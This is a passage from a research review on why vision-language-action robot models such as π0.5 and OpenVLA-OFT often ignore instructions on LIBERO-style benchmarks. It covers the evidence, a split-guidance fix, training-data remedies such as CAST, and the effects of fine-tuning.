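Other tests had already suggested that instructions have little effect on what VLAs do. In *LIBERO-PRO*, robots made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string such as "xxx". They also reached for a bottle of salad dressing that the researchers had removed. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording instructions lowered success less than most other changes, such as moving the camera. To find out why, they changed the target object, such as from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually kept going for the original object. Fei, Wang and colleagues also tested blank instructions and reported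 a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the longest tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues found the largest drop in LIBERO-Goal.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, wrote 59 new tasks for unchanged LIBERO scenes and grouped them by what the new instruction changed. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the instruction named a different object to move, but failed all 260 trials when it had to put the usual object somewhere else.

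π0.5's scores vary widely with what a test changes:

| Test | What changes | π0.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF | The task, in a familiar scene | 13.2% |
| LangGap | The task, in a familiar scene | 21.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, Task | The task, in a familiar scene | 29.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, Position | The positions of objects | 31.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Wording, camera, lighting and four other conditions | 84.6% |

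The two LIBERO-PRO figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the LIBERO-Plus total comes from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The LIBERO-Plus score is high partly because the task stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues found that some robots respond to the name of an object by reaching for a memorised location instead of the object itself. They kept the scene the same, asked for a different object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. With OpenVLA-OFT and two other models, it closed at the location of the scene's old task. With π0 and, in most trials, π0.5, it closed where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, even though the object was now somewhere else.

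In π0.5, the instruction can affect the actions directly or by helping the network find the named object in the image. To see how this failure happens, the researchers blocked each route inside the network. With the object moved, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, because the object was in its usual place and both routes directed the robot there.

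This exposes a weakness of CAG, which amplifies everything the instruction contributes, including the tendency to reach for the memorised place. For example, after the researchers moved the alphabet soup, the robot reached it in 21 of 50 trials without guidance but only 5 of 50 with guidance. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter that was now in the soup's old place.

Their alternative adjusts the two routes separately at each step in which π0.5 generates its actions:

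$$\tilde v=v+5\,v_g-v_d$$

Here v is the network's usual prediction, v_g is the part that depends on finding the named object in the image, and v_d is the part that comes directly from the instruction. The method raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a set of tasks with moved objects, while success on standard LIBERO fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. But on LIBERO-CF it reached 18.2%, about the same as CAG. It doesn't help with objects that π0.5 can't locate from their names, such as the barbecue sauce.

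### Training on more than one task per scene

Guidance doesn't remove the cause, which is that the training images reveal the task. The more direct remedy is to train on data in which the same scene appears with different instructions that require different actions. Rewording the instructions isn't enough. A hundred ways of saying "put the bowl on the stove" make the instruction harder to predict from the image, but the correct action stays the same, so the network can still predict it without the words.

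Collecting such demonstrations for every scene is expensive. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generated them from existing recordings. If a recording showed a robot driving straight down a path, a vision-language model might propose a different instruction, such as turning right at an orange table, and a simple command, "turn right". A second policy, trained only on simple commands, then produced a short sequence of actions for the turn. The new instruction and actions went into the training data alongside the originals, with the same starting image.

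VLAs trained on this data succeeded about twice as often as otherwise identical VLAs trained without it, both in driving a real robot and in handling objects with a real arm. For the arm, the advantage appeared only when there were distracting objects, because without them the image already showed what to do. Human judges considered only about 70% of the invented instructions correct. The method also generates no images of what the robot would see after the turn, so the VLA gets no practice at continuing the new task.

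A few real demonstrations can be just as useful. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less familiar tasks on their real robot and ran ten trials of each:

| Demonstrations per new task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Adding a second demonstration helped about as much as adding guidance to the first, and doing both worked best. Without demonstrations, the only successes were on one task, putting a cup on a plate.

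Teaching many new tasks at once is harder than teaching one. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on one new task and raised its success rate from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, it reached 28% on the new ones. With all 40 original tasks included, it reached only 4%. They consider this a fundamental limitation of current VLAs. But they adjusted only a small set of added parameters on a single graphics card, so the results may reflect that training method more than VLAs in general.

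### From fine-tuned models to broadly trained robots

LIBERO is close to a worst case for instruction following. Its training data usually pair each layout with one task, and the models in these tests were fine-tuned on those tasks. The real-robot experiment was also deliberately imbalanced, with 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative. A robot trained on many tasks in each of many homes should associate each scene less strongly with a single task, so the success rates on LIBERO-CF don't estimate how often it would follow instructions.

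The problem also appears outside LIBERO. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without any instructions and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. The model succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. Glossop and colleagues found the problem in real robots trained on large collections of recordings. Their ordinary VLA often wavered when several actions were plausible, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth.

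A model can lose the ability to connect words with objects even during broad training. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of π0 and π0.5 from before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO. Both start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention follows a named object when it moves. π0 lost this ability during its general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO, while π0.5 kept it. The comparison measured attention rather than behaviour, so it doesn't show how well either model would have followed new instructions before fine-tuning.

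Fine-tuning is also a normal way to use these models. Someone who buys a broadly trained robot may record a few dozen demonstrations of its most frequent job and expect it to keep following other instructions. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 20 trials at picking up a Rubik's Cube or a small basketball, neither of which was in its fine-tuning data. In 7 of the 9 failures it went for a different object, and in 4 of those 7 the object was the cup from its fine-tuning data.
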